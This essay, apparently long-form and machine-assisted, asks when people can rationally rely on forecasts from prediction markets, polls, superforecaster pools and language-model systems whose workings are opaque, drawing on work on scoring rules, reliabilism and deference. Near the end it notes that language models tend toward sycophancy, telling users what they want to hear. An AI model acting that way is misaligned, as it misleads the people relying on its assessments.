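# When it is rational to rely on information aggregators whose mechanism nobody understands

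## Four kinds of aggregator and what is not understood about them

An information aggregator is any process that combines information from many people or texts into one answer. The answer is usually a probability, such as a 30% chance that a candidate wins an election. Four kinds of aggregator now produce these probabilities. Prediction markets are exchanges where people trade contracts on future events. Prediction polls collect probabilities from many people and combine them by a formula. Superforecaster pools include only a small group of people with excellent records in past forecasting tournaments. Language-model forecasting systems run large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, over news and other text, and merge the results of several runs.

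People who use these aggregators can see the answer and can often read the rules, but they cannot follow every step from the inputs to a particular answer. In that sense, the process is opaque to them. Relying on the answer means acting or reasoning as if it were about right. Whether that can be rational for someone who cannot follow the steps is an old question about experts and instruments. It is harder to answer when the stakes are high and the outcome is years away, as with many forecasts about advanced AI.

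### Prices and dispersed knowledge

The idea that one number can carry knowledge that no one person has in full comes from economics. In *The Use of Knowledge in Society*, Friedrich Hayek (1945) argued against central planning on the grounds that the facts a planner would need exist only as "dispersed bits of incomplete and frequently contradictory knowledge" held by separate people. Much of this is knowledge of a particular time and place, such as which machine is idle or which ship has room in its hold. Statistics cannot convey it, because a statistician has to lump together items whose differences may matter a great deal to a particular decision.

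Hayek's example is a shortage of tin, caused either by a new use for the metal or by the loss of a source of supply. Tin's users economise, other firms switch to substitutes, and the adjustment spreads through the economy, although hardly anyone taking part knows which of the two events caused it. Hayek thought it very significant that they did not need to know. He compared the price system to a telecommunications system that lets producers watch a few pointers, as an engineer watches dials.

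This is a respectable precedent for acting on a number without knowing how it came about. But the users of tin do well enough if they adjust their use in the right direction, and Hayek granted that their adjustments are probably never perfect. Someone who uses a contract price as a forecast, reading 30 cents as a 30% chance, needs the number itself to be about right.

### Prediction markets

A prediction market contract pays a fixed sum, such as $1, if an event happens and nothing if it does not. If the price is 30 cents, a trader who thinks the event has a 45% chance expects to gain 15 cents on each contract bought, while one who thinks it has a 20% chance expects to gain 10 cents on each contract sold. Buying raises the price and selling lowers it, and observers read the current price as the market's probability for the event.

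There are two common ways of matching buyers with sellers. Atanasov, Witkowski and colleagues (2024), in *Crowd Prediction Systems*, compared them using data from the Good Judgment Project, a research team that competed in a US intelligence agency's forecasting tournament from 2011 to 2015. In a continuous double auction the traders deal with each other. They post bids (offers to buy) and asks (offers to sell) on an order book, and a trade goes through when a bid meets an ask. If few people are interested in a question, the book is thin and there may be nobody to trade with. The economist Robin Hanson's alternative, the logarithmic market scoring rule, supplies an automated market maker that always quotes a price:

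price of "yes" = $100 × e^(y/b) / (e^(y/b) + e^(n/b))

Here y and n are the quantities traded on "yes" and "no", and b sets how much trading it takes to move the price. The project used play money, contracts worth $100 and a b of 250. Buying 100 shares of "yes" on a new question priced at $50 cost about $55 a share and moved the price to $59.87. The project used the last price at midnight Pacific Time as the day's forecast.

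All of this is public, and anyone with the record of trades could recompute the move from $50 to $59.87 to the cent. But the record does not show why anybody traded. A purchase of 100 shares moves the price by the same amount whether the buyer has seen an unpublished poll or has misread the question. A later order may add information or may only be a reaction to an earlier one. The evidence behind the move is scattered among the traders, and none of them has all of it.

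### Prediction polls and superforecasters

In a prediction poll, forecasters submit probabilities instead of trading. An organiser combines the forecasts, and each forecaster receives an accuracy score once the question resolves, meaning that its outcome is known. The simplest way to combine forecasts is to take their mean. The median, or middle forecast, is less affected by an extreme forecast. For forecasts of 5%, 10% and 90%, the mean is 35% and the median is 10%.

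The Good Judgment Project used a more elaborate formula. For teams of ordinary forecasters in its final season it kept only the most recent 20% of forecasts on a question. It then gave more weight to people with a good record, to those who updated often or spent longer on the platform, and to those with high scores on tests of intelligence and political knowledge. Past accuracy mattered most: the best forecaster counted for about 16 times as much as the median one. Finally the project "extremized" the weighted mean p, pushing it away from 50%:

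adjusted probability = p^a / (p^a + (1 − p)^a)

With a = 1, the forecast doesn't change. With a = 1.5, the project's setting for ordinary teams, 70% becomes 78% and 30% becomes 22%. The theory of combining judgements deals with when forecasts should be moved away from 50% in this way. The organisers chose the settings by fitting them to earlier seasons, so a user has to assume that new questions resemble the old ones.

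Anyone who has the forecasts and the weights can calculate a poll's result by hand. But the inputs are opaque, because forecasters need not explain their numbers. Two people who both submit 40% may have read the same newspaper article or reached the figure from unrelated evidence, and the mean is the same in either case.

A superforecaster pool selects its members by past performance. After each season the Good Judgment Project invited the top 2% of participants, ranked by accuracy score in the polls and by final earnings in the markets. In the last season 139 of these superforecasters worked in ten teams of 12 to 16 people. Teammates could share information, but each submitted their own forecast and they did not have to agree. They could revise as often as they liked. An unrevised forecast carried over to the next day and counted again in the daily score, so neglecting a question when the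 news changed could hurt a forecaster's score.

Selecting people on their results can find good forecasters without first knowing what makes them good. Atanasov and colleagues cite earlier research in which fluid intelligence, thinking style and engagement correlated with accuracy, while education, professional experience and eminence had surprisingly little to do with it. These correlations describe who tends to do well, but they don't explain how a given team came to 12% on a given question. Unlike traders in an anonymous market, the team's members can be asked, though people's accounts of their own judgement may be incomplete. Some forecasters are also selected partly because they were lucky. Among forecasters whom the project had not promoted, the correlation between one season's rank and the next was 0.38 in the polls and 0.20 in the markets, where 1 would mean that the earlier rank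 predicted the later one perfectly.

### Language-model forecasting systems

A large language model begins as a statistical model of text, trained to predict the next piece of a text. After each round of predictions, the training program adjusts the model's internal numbers to reduce the error. People then rate sample answers, and further training shifts the model towards the kind they prefer. The finished model will give a probability for nearly any question, but its training text stops at some date, so builders of forecasting systems add search. *Two Heads Are Better Than One* (2026) describes an early example, built by Halawi and colleagues in 2024, that combined information retrieval with structured reasoning and several model predictions.

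*AIA Forecaster* (Alur, Stadie and colleagues, 2025) describes a fuller design from the investment firm Bridgewater. Several independent copies of a model, known as agents, receive the same question. Each searches a news database, using earlier results to choose new queries, then writes out its reasoning and gives a probability. A supervisor agent compares the reasoning, looks for disagreements and runs more searches to settle them, often by checking a fact or looking up a base rate (how often events of that type have happened before). It then gives a single probability, which a statistical correction known as Platt scaling moves away from 50%.

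Each stage corrects a fault. Single runs were unstable because a run could miss a key piece of information, use the wrong base rate, or sometimes produce an outlier by chance. When Alur and colleagues had a supervisor model read all the forecasts and choose a final number, the result was less accurate than a plain average because the model gave outliers too much weight. Limiting the supervisor to disputed points worked better. The probabilities were also too close to 50%, so an event that deserved 85% might get 60%. Platt scaling corrects this, and is a generalised form of extremizing, the method the Good Judgment Project used on human forecasts.

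Other systems are simpler. According to *One Fabrication Is Enough* (2026), xAI's system for ForecastBench, a benchmark that compares AI forecasters with superforecasters, reports the mean of eight independent forecasts, with no supervisor or correction. The system in *Global Merger-Arbitrage Forecasting with Language Models* (2026) takes the median of five forecasts of whether a company merger will go through.

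To the user, this looks like quick research. In the Astral Codex Ten blog post *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, Scott Alexander describes asking a system from the company FutureSearch how likely it was that the rate of colds would halve by 2040. The system took five minutes, cost $8, and gave him an answer of 7% with a four-part explanation and 212 sources.

That is more than any market price comes with, and a reader can check the sources. But the explanation is also text that a model generated, so it does not establish that those reasons produced the 7%. The model gets from the question to the number through an enormous amount of matrix arithmetic. The company that runs it can record every operation, but nobody can yet translate the record into a full account of why the answer was 7% and not 12%. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Social Technology* says there is "no mystery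 to the math", but that many details of how the models work remain obscure, including internal representations that may match no human concept.

Some companies also keep their designs secret. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reports that Torchcast, whose entries headed ForecastBench's preliminary leaderboard in July 2026, describes its design only in outline and calls it proprietary. Publishing the design would end the secrecy but wouldn't explain the system's arithmetic.

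### What "opaque" means

The standard definition of epistemic opacity comes from the philosophy of computer simulation. In *The philosophical novelty of computer simulation methods*, Paul Humphreys (2008) defines a process as epistemically opaque to a person at a given time if the person does not then know all its "epistemically relevant elements", roughly the parts that bear on whether the output deserves belief. The process is *essentially* opaque if the person's nature makes it impossible to know them all.

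Opacity on this definition is relative to a person. A trader who has just moved a price partly understands it, even if an onlooker doesn't, and Torchcast's engineers understand their pipeline better than their customers do. Humphreys also distinguished the opacity of simulations from that of a proof divided among a large group. No member of the group understands the whole proof, but people can still do and check the work, whereas the computations in a simulation are too fast and too complex for any person or group to reproduce. A language model resembles the simulation, while markets and polls resemble the divided proof, at least in principle, because an investigator with unlimited time could interview every participant.

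Beisbart (2021), in *Opacity thought through*, finds the definition unclear. If a computation is divided into a few large pieces, a scientist may well know them all, and then nothing is opaque. If it is divided into single additions, it is doubtful that every addition is relevant. He proposes instead that a method is opaque to the extent that people find it difficult to know and understand why its outcomes arise. This suits forecasts better, because someone deciding whether to rely on "7%" doesn't need to know every multiplication behind it or, if it is a market price, everything each trader read. It would help them to understand enough to tell good evidence from bad, and a poll whose members write down their reasons probably offers more of that understanding than a price or a model's output alone.

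Farrell, Gopnik and colleagues (2025), in *Large AI models are cultural and social technologies*, place language models in an old family of institutions that includes markets, bureaucracies and democracies. These institutions produce "lossy" summaries, which drop most of the detail in a way that cannot be reversed. Citing Hayek, they treat a price as such a summary of economic life and a large model as a summary of human writing. On this view, someone who asks a chatbot for help with a job application is dealing indirectly with thousands of earlier applicants.

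The comparison shows that people have long depended on summaries nobody can unpack, but not that doing so is wise. Farrell and colleagues give counterexamples, including the central banks that relied on a few key variables and paid little attention to housing before 2008. They also expect models to be least accurate on situations that were rare in the training data or are entirely new, which describes many questions about advanced AI. The analogy with markets is weak in one important respect, because a trader who is wrong loses money, whereas training on text rewards a likely continuation whether or not it is true. Farrell and colleagues also claim that large models are not agents. This is hard to reconcile with systems that choose their own searches, but the comparison with prices does not depend on it.

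### Scoring an answer without seeing the workings

Scoring a forecast requires only the stated probability and the outcome, so the same test works for a market, a poll or a model. Good forecasters have both calibration and discrimination. A forecaster is well calibrated if its stated probabilities match frequencies, so that events given 20% happen about 20% of the time. It discriminates well if it gives higher probabilities to the events that happen than to those that do not.

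A forecaster can have the first quality without the second. Suppose five of ten yes/no questions turn out "yes". Anna answers 50% every time. Half of her 50% events happen, so she is perfectly calibrated, but her forecasts don't help anyone decide which of the ten events to prepare for. Ben answers 80% on five questions and 20% on the other five. Four of his five 80% events happen, and so does one of his five 20% events. Clara sorts the questions as Ben does but answers 90% and 10%.

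| Forecaster | Probabilities stated | Share that happened | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anna | 50% | 50% | 0.25 |
| Ben | 80% and 20% | 80% and 20% | 0.16 |
| Clara | 90% and 10% | 80% and 20% | 0.17 |

The Brier score in the last column is the squared difference between the probability and the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if not), averaged over the questions. Lower scores are better. Ben is off by 0.2 on eight questions and by 0.8 on two, which gives (8 × 0.04 + 2 × 0.64) / 10 = 0.16. Clara discriminates as well as Ben, but her score is slightly worse because she is overconfident.

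The meteorologist Glenn Brier, in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability* (1950), added the squared error for "rain" to the squared error for "no rain", so his scale runs from 0 to 2 and doubles the figures above. Both versions are in use, and people can easily compare scores from different scales by mistake. In Brier's own example, it rained on three occasions out of ten, and the actual forecasts scored 0.19. A forecaster who said 30% every time would have been perfectly calibrated but would have scored 0.42, the best possible score for an unvarying forecast. Brier warned that a good match between forecast and observed frequencies does not by itself show how useful the forecasts are.

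A scoring rule should also give forecasters no reason to misreport what they think. Gneiting and Raftery (2005), in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, call a rule proper if reporting one's real probability gives the best expected score, and strictly proper if no other report does as well. The Brier score is strictly proper. The absolute difference between probability and outcome is not proper, as the teaching notes *Proper Scoring Rules* (2026) point out. Suppose a forecaster believes that an event has a 70% chance. Under the absolute rule, she expects a penalty of 0.42 if she reports 70% and 0.30 if she reports 100%, so she does better by exaggerating. Under the Brier rule, the expected penalties for those reports are 0.21 and 0.30, so she does better by reporting 70%.

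The Brier score also equals uncertainty, which depends only on the questions, minus discrimination, plus calibration error. For Ben that is 0.25 − 0.09 + 0, and for Clara 0.25 − 0.09 + 0.01. Atanasov and colleagues split scores the same way for 136 questions from the tournament's last season, on Brier's doubled scale. Calibration error was nearly the same for the superforecaster teams (0.009) and the ordinary ones (0.008), so anyone who checked only calibration would have found no reason to prefer the superforecasters. Their better overall score, 0.18 against 0.25, came entirely from discrimination, which was 0.44 against 0.37.

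## Philosophical arguments for and against trusting a source one cannot inspect

People can learn how accurate an aggregator has been without understanding how it works, but philosophers disagree about whether a good record is enough to justify believing its next answer. Some think it is. Others want to see the workings, or at least want somebody who understands them and can take responsibility for them. Even people who accept a source face a problem when their own evidence contradicts it, as it often does. Most of the writing on these questions concerns simulations, image classifiers and medical AI, whose outputs are usually right or wrong. Some of the arguments change for forecasts, because forecasts are probabilities.

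### Reliability without inspection

Nobody can check a claim about all the natural numbers one number at a time, so mathematicians trust general methods of proof. *Grounds for trust* (Durán and Formanek 2018) describes a similar problem with computer simulations, which run through far more steps than a person could follow. If people could believe a result only after surveying every step, they would have to reject most of what simulations produce.

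Durán and Formanek's answer is computational reliabilism. It builds on the philosopher Alvin Goldman's process reliabilism, which holds that a belief is justified if it comes from a process that tends to produce true beliefs. In their version, someone who believes a result because a reliable computation produced it is justified, even if nobody can follow the computation.

Durán and Formanek name four sources of evidence that a computation is reliable, none of which requires following the computation: verification and validation (checking that a program does the intended calculation and that its results fit the world), robustness analysis (checking that results survive small changes), the history of similar methods, and expert knowledge. All four apply to forecasting. Anyone with the data can rerun a poll's formula and score its old forecasts. A user can run a language-model system again with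 the question reworded, look up how earlier systems of the same design performed, and ask the builders what faults they know of.

Medicine has long relied on treatments that nobody could explain. Doctors prescribed aspirin as a painkiller for nearly a century without understanding how it worked, and they have used lithium to stabilise mood for half a century although its mechanism is still uncertain. Plausible explanations have also misled doctors. Surgeons long preferred radical mastectomy on the theory that removing as much tissue as possible would keep breast cancer from returning, until clinical trials showed that the theory was false. When causal knowledge is this incomplete, a careful trial is better evidence that a treatment works than a good account of its mechanism.

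The comparison with drugs supports trusting opaque forecasters that have passed something like a trial. But a drug trial measures a chosen outcome in many patients with a particular condition, and its result does not automatically extend to other conditions. If an aggregator has a good record of forecasting elections a month ahead, using it to forecast the long-run effects of advanced AI is closer to prescribing a headache drug for a different disease.

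Even a high score on the right kind of test can mislead. *Beyond transparency* (Durán 2025) discusses a neural network that the computer scientists Xiaolin Wu and Xi Zhang trained on about 1,850 ID photos to separate "criminals" from "non-criminals". It scored 0.954 on a standard measure of discrimination, which means it would correctly rank a pair of photos, one from each group, about 95% of the time. When Wu and Zhang retrained it with randomly assigned labels, its accuracy fell to 48%, so the original network had evidently picked up a real difference between the two sets of photos. Durán denies that this justifies believing that a given person is a criminal. Who counts as a criminal depends on laws and social conditions, and the network contained no information about either.

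Durán therefore asks that a system embody sound knowledge of its subject as well as perform well technically, and that its results survive debate and replication by the communities concerned. This objection applies less to forecasts, because they can be tested by whether the event happened, but it still applies in part. An aggregator may predict very well whether a question about "human-level AI" will resolve "yes", even though the resolution criteria (a score on some benchmark, for example) have little to do with what the reader meant by the phrase.

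### Rare errors with serious consequences

Humphreys, whose definition of opacity most of this literature uses, later argued that counting correct answers is the wrong way to judge reliability. As Durán's *In defense of reliabilist epistemology of algorithms* (2025) reconstructs the argument, a single error can be so bad that people should stop regarding the system as reliable, even if it hardly changes the percentage of correct answers.

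The loss of the European rocket Ariane 5 in 1996 shows what he had in mind. Its guidance software included modules that had worked properly in the older Ariane 4, but Ariane 5 flew differently. About 37 seconds after launch, the software tried to store the rocket's horizontal velocity in a 16-bit format too small for it. The rocket veered off course, began to break up and destroyed itself. This one failure was a negligible fraction of all the times the software had run.

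Durán accepts that such errors are a problem and asks what was wrong with the evidence for reliability in each case. A face-recognition system may have an excellent record on uncovered faces and then fail when people start to wear masks. Users should then stop relying on it until conditions return to normal or someone adapts the system, but they needn't discard it. In Wu and Zhang's case, the evidence was of the wrong kind. In a third case, an American drug-monitoring system flagged a woman as a drug shopper because her pets' prescriptions were in her name, a possibility nobody had checked for. Durán proposes rerunning the system under the same conditions when a fault may be random, since an error that recurs is almost certainly systematic. He grants that these measures probably won't cover every case.

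Most of them also work only after something has gone wrong, and nobody can rerun a rocket launch. The exception is the lesson of the masks, since people can ask in advance whether a record comes from conditions like the present ones. Ariane's engineers could have asked that about the modules they reused, and a user can ask it about an aggregator whose record consists of elections and interest rates.

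Humphreys's worry is harder to address when the source gives probabilities. If an aggregator assigns an event a 2% chance and the event happens, the forecast may still have been sound, because one in fifty such events should happen. A single outcome therefore wouldn't justify withdrawing trust. It also wouldn't reveal an error if the aggregator assigned 2% when the evidence supported 10%, and that error could be very serious if the event were a catastrophe.

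### The case for seeing the workings

In a well-known example that Durán retells, an image classifier meant to tell huskies from wolves relied on snow in the background. Such a system can score well as long as the wolves in its test photos stand in snow. Someone who checks which parts of the picture it uses can find the fault before it mistakes a husky in snow for a wolf.

A neural network trained on hospital records to predict deaths from pneumonia ranked patients with asthma as less likely to die than others. This was accurate, but only because hospitals usually sent asthma patients straight to intensive care. A hospital that used the ranking to decide who could go home would have put those patients in danger, and the network's accuracy score would not have revealed the problem.

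According to Durán and Jongsma (2021), in *Who is afraid of black box algorithms?*, the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin concludes from such problems that sensitive practices such as medicine must exclude black-box algorithms altogether. The philosopher Kathleen Creel takes a more moderate position. She distinguishes between knowledge of the algorithm, knowledge of the code that carries it out, and knowledge of a particular run, so that scientists who can't have all three can seek whichever kind would help them catch errors. By that standard, a prediction market is already partly transparent, since only the traders' reasons are unknown.

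Durán and Jongsma doubt that explanations solve the problem. People usually explain a black box with a second program, which might produce a heat map of the parts of an X-ray that mattered most. But the second program is opaque too, and its picture may be appealing but wrong. Anyone who trusts the heat map needs a reason to trust the program that drew it, and explaining that program with a third would raise the same problem.

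This regress can end, because people can test explanations. Peters (2024), in *Living with Uncertainty*, lists several ways to do so. Researchers can hide the parts of an image that an explanation picks out and see whether the classifier's performance drops. They can also compare different explanation methods on the same case, or change one feature at a time and see whether the output changes. Peters admits that no single method is foolproof but thinks that several together can justify confidence.

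If that is right, the two camps are closer than they appear. An explanation that has passed such tests is further evidence about reliability, and it is most useful when few outcomes are known. A user with ten thousand resolved questions could do without it, but if only a handful have resolved, finding that a forecaster relies on an irrelevant cue, like snow, could matter more than its score. How much such inspection has found in practice is an empirical question.

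### Who answers for the answer

Inkeri Koskinen's objection in *We Have No Satisfactory Social Epistemology of AI-Based Science* (2023) is about responsibility. It starts from the philosopher Annette Baier's distinction between trust, which can be betrayed, and reliance, which can only be disappointed. On this view, modern science needs trust in the full sense. A biologist who can't check a colleague's statistics has to trust that the colleague used accepted methods and didn't cheat. Opaque instruments fit into the same network of trust as long as somebody understands them and takes responsibility for how they work. Koskinen calls reliance on many AI systems "blind" because nobody, including the developers, can do this for them.

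One of Koskinen's examples is a small, round, multicoloured printed patch that other researchers designed to attack image classifiers. Classifiers label a picture containing the patch as a toaster, whatever else it shows, and it isn't entirely clear why. Koskinen agrees that Durán and Formanek describe well how scientists use opaque systems, but she objects that their theory leaves out responsibility.

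Her complaint would apply to markets too, even though they consist of people. Each trader is responsible for their own bets, and the exchange is responsible for running the trades properly, but nobody is responsible for the price. A superforecaster pool is less open to this complaint, since a user can ask a named forecaster why she said 3%.

Peters replies that Koskinen's standard would also rule out trust in scientists, because human minds are opaque. A neuroradiologist who diagnoses Alzheimer's disease can point to plaques on the scan, describe her training and cite her past accuracy, but she cannot guarantee that nothing else influenced her diagnosis. Developers can offer similar support for an AI system by validating it with experts, monitoring it and testing explanations of what it does. Peters also thinks that trust comes in degrees, so some remaining uncertainty should reduce trust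 without eliminating it.

Koskinen had anticipated the comparison between opaque systems and human minds. She argues that how a scientist reached a conclusion doesn't matter, because the scientist has to publish a justification that others can check. It may be impossible to give such a justification for a conclusion that comes from an opaque system. Peters is probably right that a full account of what caused a judgement is too much to ask of anybody, but Koskinen's argument is a good one when applied to single forecasts. Readers can check a published proof without trusting its author, whereas the only support for a bare "7%" is its source's track record. If the forecast comes with reasons, readers can check them, but the reasons may not be enough to justify the exact figure.

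*Of Opaque Oracles* answers Koskinen with a counterexample, AlphaFold2, an AI system that predicts the shapes of proteins. Scientists rely on it although nobody fully understands what it learned in training, which shows that good science can use such a system. Their reliance is reasonable because laboratories can determine a protein's structure by experiment and compare it with the prediction, whereas nobody can yet check a forecast about 2040 against the outcome.

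Schmidt and Blatt (2026) make a more practical proposal for repairing computational reliabilism in *Responsible Assessment of Beliefs Based on Computational Results*. They use the example of a robot that helps police officers explore places such as a suspected bomb laboratory. Its AI components may come from hundreds of developers. If the screen shows "door, 100%", an inexperienced officer may take the door as certain, while someone who knows the system's limits will be more careful. The person and the machine together therefore have to be reliable. Similarly, an experienced user will check how much trading lies behind a market price of 2% before reading it as a 2% chance.

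Schmidt and Blatt also argue that the required level of reliability rises with the stakes. In an example they borrow, someone correctly believes that the bank is open on Saturday. That belief is good enough to act on if a late deposit would mean only a small fine, but the same person ought to check the opening hours if a late deposit would be disastrous. Working out how many resolved questions it takes to establish a given level of reliability is a statistical problem. Durán and Jongsma call reliability necessary but not sufficient for a doctor's decision to act. Even a perfectly reliable forecast doesn't settle what to do, since a 2% chance of catastrophe may still call for expensive precautions.

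Few users can assess any of this, so Schmidt and Blatt want independent certifiers. Developers would give the certifiers a "construction model" that describes the main components, the design choices, the problems the developers foresee and what they have done about them. For forecasting, a certifier could confirm that the forecasts were on file before the outcomes were known and that the published score covers every question, not only those where the forecasts did well. A certifier could also examine a secret design such as Torchcast's in confidence. This would partly meet Koskinen's demand, because somebody would answer for the testing, although nobody could yet answer for a particular forecast.

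### Replacing one's own judgement

Bjerring and Busch argue in *Artificial intelligence and patient-centered decision making* that if AI systems become more accurate and reliable than doctors, doctors will be obliged, other things being equal, to align their verdicts with the AI's. It is less clear what should then happen to a doctor's own reasons. On the preemption view, the AI's verdict should replace them, while on the total evidence view, the doctor should weigh the verdict as one piece of evidence with the rest.

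Lange (2025), in *Epistemic Deference to AI*, applies both views to AI. He traces the main argument for preemption, the track-record argument, to Joseph Raz and Linda Zagzebski. On this argument, if a source is right more often than you are, the best way to be right is to adopt its answers, because mixing in your own judgement will move you away from the more reliable source.

A hypothetical example shows how strong this argument is. Suppose a source answers 900 of 1,000 yes/no questions correctly, a user answers 700 correctly, and their mistakes are independent. They will disagree on 340 questions, and the source will be right on 270 of those. If the user always sides with the source, she gets 900 right. If she tosses a coin whenever they disagree, which may feel more balanced, she gets about 800 right.

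Philosophers developed the track-record argument with human authorities in mind, and it may not apply to AI systems or markets. Bell (2026), in *The Turk Is Mechanical, and Yet He Plays*, points out that most accounts of testimony require an intention to communicate, which present AI systems probably lack. He suggests treating them as if they were human witnesses wherever the comparison helps. Market prices also lack intentions, but the track-record argument requires only that the source be more accurate than the user.

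Lange still rejects preemption, on grounds he thinks are stronger for AI than for human experts. An authority may lack some reason the user has, and users of a very successful system are tempted to assume it has already taken everything into account. Systems that also select what people read can trap them in a distorted picture of the world. A doctor who sets aside her own reasoning in favour of a bare verdict is left without any reasons.

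The last objection is mainly about understanding. Somebody who only wants the most accurate probability available loses no accuracy by relying on a better estimate instead of her own weaker reasons. But she becomes less able to notice when the estimate is wrong, which matters more the longer she has to wait for the outcome.

### Lange's four grounds for withholding deference

In place of preemption, Lange proposes that users defer by default to a source of proven superiority, but withhold or revisit their deference on any of four grounds:

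- **Domain mismatch:** the question lies outside the area in which the source has proved itself.
- **Signs of bias:** there is evidence of systematic bias or recurring errors.
- **A conflicting authority:** a comparably reliable person or system disagrees.
- **New evidence:** the user has reasons of her own that the source plausibly did not consider.

If none of these applies, the user defers. Following Lange's rule therefore leads to much the same decisions as preemption in ordinary cases, and the two differ over the exceptions.

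Domain mismatch is the exception to default deference that covers the most forecasts about advanced AI. Most aggregators have built their track records on questions that resolve within months, so this exception would suspend default deference on nearly every question about the coming decades. An aggregator may still be more accurate on these questions than a user with no track record in any area, but the track-record argument can't show that it is.

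A user can still defer to a system that shows signs of bias if the bias is known. If the system's probabilities are too close to 50%, as those of Alur and colleagues' system were before correction, she can move them further from 50% herself without losing anything. Bias is a reason not to defer when nobody knows its size or direction.

Authorities also often conflict. A market and a panel of superforecasters, for example, may give different estimates for the same event. Under Lange's rule, the user should stop deferring to one of them, but the rule doesn't cover what she should believe instead. Falling back on her own opinion would be odd if both are more accurate than she is. The obvious alternative is to combine the two estimates, and existing theory covers when and how to do this.

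### Deference as an equation

Philosophers who work with probabilities state deference more exactly. A user defers to a source about an event A if

P(A | source gives x) = x

The left-hand side is the user's probability for A, supposing that the source gives A a probability of x. If she defers, she is committed before she looks up the forecast to adopting whatever probability it gives, whether that is 2% or 40%.

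Good calibration doesn't earn a source this treatment from everyone. A user with strong evidence for an event would be foolish to trade her own 90% for the 50% that Anna, the perfectly calibrated forecaster in the earlier example, gives to everything. What matters is whether deference survives the user's own evidence, E:

P(A | source gives x, and E) = x

This equation expresses preemption, and it holds only if E adds nothing to what the source's answer already reflects. Someone who holds the total evidence view can accept it whenever that condition is met. Much of the dispute between the two views is therefore factual, about what information the source had and how well it used that information.

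The philosopher Ned Hall distinguished two kinds of expert along these lines. A database expert knows more than you do. If the expert has all your evidence and more, and reasons sensibly, the second equation holds and you can adopt the number as it stands. An analyst expert is better at judging what evidence shows but may not have yours. In that case you should adopt the probability the expert would give after learning what you know:

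P(A | E, and source would give x on learning E) = x

Adam Elga similarly argued in 2007 that someone who normally defers to a weather forecaster, but has information the forecaster lacks, should defer to what the forecaster would think given that information.

Aggregators combine features of a database and an analyst. A busy market is mainly a database, because its price can reflect news that no single trader has in full. Superforecasters are closer to analysts, since they mostly work from public information and are distinguished by how well they judge it. A language model with a search tool was trained on far more text than any user has read, but it has no information about a conversation the user had yesterday.

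The simple equation also has a technical flaw. A sensible expert may doubt its own reliability, and for such "modest" experts the equation can become inconsistent. Kevin Dorst and colleagues, in *Deference Done Better*, replace it with a weaker condition that applies to any quantity X and any threshold t:

E(X | source's estimate of X is at least t) ≥ t

In the formal theory, a user fully defers to a source only if, supposing the source's estimate of a quantity is at least some number, such as 10, her own estimate is at least that number too. This condition provably holds exactly when she would prefer to base any decision on the source's opinions instead of her own, and also exactly when she expects the source's estimates to be more accurate than hers. "Any decision" is a demanding test. Many people would probably let a market's probabilities decide whether to fix their mortgage rate but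 would hesitate to let them decide whether a laboratory should switch off a safety system. If so, they defer to the market on only some matters, which the formal theory would not count as full deference.

### A source that gives 2%

A small example shows how much depends on what information the source already had. Suppose the source gives a 2% probability that a company will release a certain AI model by the end of the year. The user has learned from an engineer there that the release team has cancelled its holidays. She thinks she would hear this in 50% of cases where a release was coming and in 10% of cases where it wasn't, so her evidence has a likelihood ratio of 5.

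If the source lacked this news, she can work out the answer by imagining 1,000 questions on which it gives 2%. The event happens in 20 of them and fails to happen in 980. She would hear about cancelled holidays in 10 of the 20 and in 98 of the 980. So among the 108 cases in which she hears the news, the release happens in 10, and her probability should be 10/108, or about 9%. The same calculation in terms of odds is

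new odds = old odds × likelihood ratio = (2/98) × 5 = 10/98

If the source already had the news and weighed it properly, the answer stays at 2%, because multiplying by 5 again would count the same evidence twice.

Often she won't know which case she is in, so she should average the two answers, weighting each by how likely she thinks its case is after seeing the forecast. The table shows the result for three forecasts, with the same evidence each time.

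| Source's forecast | Source had the evidence | Source lacked it | Equal chance of either |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 2% | 9% | 6% |
| 20% | 20% | 56% | 38% |
| 50% | 50% | 83% | 67% |

The same evidence can leave a 2% event unlikely but make a 20% event probable, so it is worth finding out what information the source had. If traders had already heard rumours of a release from the company's suppliers, the engineer's remark would add less because it would partly overlap with what they knew. Given those rumours, she might expect to hear of cancelled holidays in 50% of cases with a release and 25% of cases without one. The likelihood ratio would then be 2, and her estimate would be about 4%.

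### Missing evidence as an excuse

Lange's ground of new evidence requires only that the source "plausibly" overlooked the user's reasons. With an opaque source that is nearly always plausible, because nobody can see what it considered. Someone who thinks the dangers of AI are exaggerated can cite years of experience with software that doesn't work, while someone who thinks they are underrated can cite an argument that most forecasters haven't read. As worded, this ground would let people reject almost any answer they dislike.

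The earlier numbers show that this exception helps only people who can tell when it applies. Of the 340 questions on which the user and the source disagree, suppose she has evidence the source lacked on 34, and is right on 24 of those. If she overrules the source only on those 34, her total of correct answers rises from 900 to 914. But suppose she believes she has special evidence on half of the disagreements, the 34 genuine cases and 136 others, and overrules the source on all of them. The source is right on about 85% of the 136, so her total falls to roughly 819.

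The arithmetic of the 2% example limits the abuse. To get from 2% to 50%, a user needs a likelihood ratio of 49, meaning evidence that is 49 times as likely if the event is coming as if it isn't. Hardly any anecdote or general argument is that strong. Asking users for the ratio also exposes objections with no new evidence, such as a feeling that the forecasters are naive.

A user can also try giving the evidence to the source. Lange suggests asking an AI system for an updated assessment, which comes close to what Hall's analyst case calls for. Suppose the system's estimate rises from 2% to 3% when the user adds the cancelled holidays. That implies a likelihood ratio of about 1.5, where she had put it at 5. She can no longer say that the system lacked the information, only that it gave the information too little weight. If she accepts that the system weighs evidence better than she does, she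 should say 3%.

This works only if the system responds to the evidence and not to the person. Language models tend to tell users what they want to hear, and Bell counts this sycophancy among the problems with relying on them. The user should start a new session, state the news neutrally and keep her own opinion out of it. Forecasters in a poll can respond to the evidence if she shares it with them. With a market, she can check whether the news was public and whether anyone has traded since. She can also buy contracts herself. If she believes the probability is 9% and a $1 contract costs 2 cents, she expects to gain 7 cents on each one. If she is reluctant to buy at that price, she may not quite believe her own number.

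She can also check whether her corrections all go in the same direction. People tend to look for overlooked evidence when they dislike an answer and to accept an answer they like without looking. If all of someone's departures from an aggregator make AI look safer, or all of them make it look more dangerous, the aggregator may be biased, but selective searching is at least as likely an explanation. She can guard against this by writing down the evidence and its likelihood ratio before looking at the forecast. She can then record the source's forecast and her own, and compare their Brier scores when the questions resolve. For questions that won't resolve for decades, the best substitute is her record of departures on questions that resolve sooner.

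## What theory says about when combining judgements works

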